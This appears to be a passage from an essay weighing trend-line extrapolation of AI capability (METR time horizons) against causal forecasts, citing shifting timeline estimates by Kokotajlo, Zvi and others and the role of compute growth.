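There is a good case for trusting the trend line over causal explanations of it. Someone who lists a trend's causes can usually see why each might run out, but not what will replace it. The time horizon kept doubling while developers shifted effort from larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A forecaster who had tied the trend to pre-training alone would have expected it to slow.

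Adding causes to the models hasn't obviously made forecasts steadier either. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when work on the scenario began. In December 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a forecast of "around 2030", and in November 2026 it was 2027 again. The milestones differ slightly, but METR's estimates of the doubling time moved in only one direction over the same period. One reason for such swings, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, is that small changes in acceleration can produce large changes in the date. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

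How well the trend line predicted progress depends on which line is used. METR's original trend, which doubled every seven months, would have put the time horizon at about six or seven hours in November 2026, but the best models were at around 40 hours. The faster line did well because forecasters had already noticed that progress was faster. Someone forecasting in 2024 would have had to guess that it was about to speed up.

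All of these tests took place while spending, chips and staff were growing. Suppose one person believes that the trend will continue even if compute stops growing, and another believes that the trend would then stop as well. Both would have expected the same results so far. By the rule for likelihood ratios, the trend line's past successes don't change the odds between the two views, and neither would more successes under the same conditions. Spain's economy grew every year from 1994 to 2008, and a forecaster who extended that growth would have been right until the credit that supported it ran out.

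The trend in measured capability has continued through changes in method, which is evidence that it doesn't depend on any one technique. There hasn't yet been a long slowdown in total inputs. Compute growth slows only after 2029 in Kwa's model, and from about 2028 in OpenAI's projections. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, AI will have taken over AI research before anyone can see whether the trend continues through such a slowdown.
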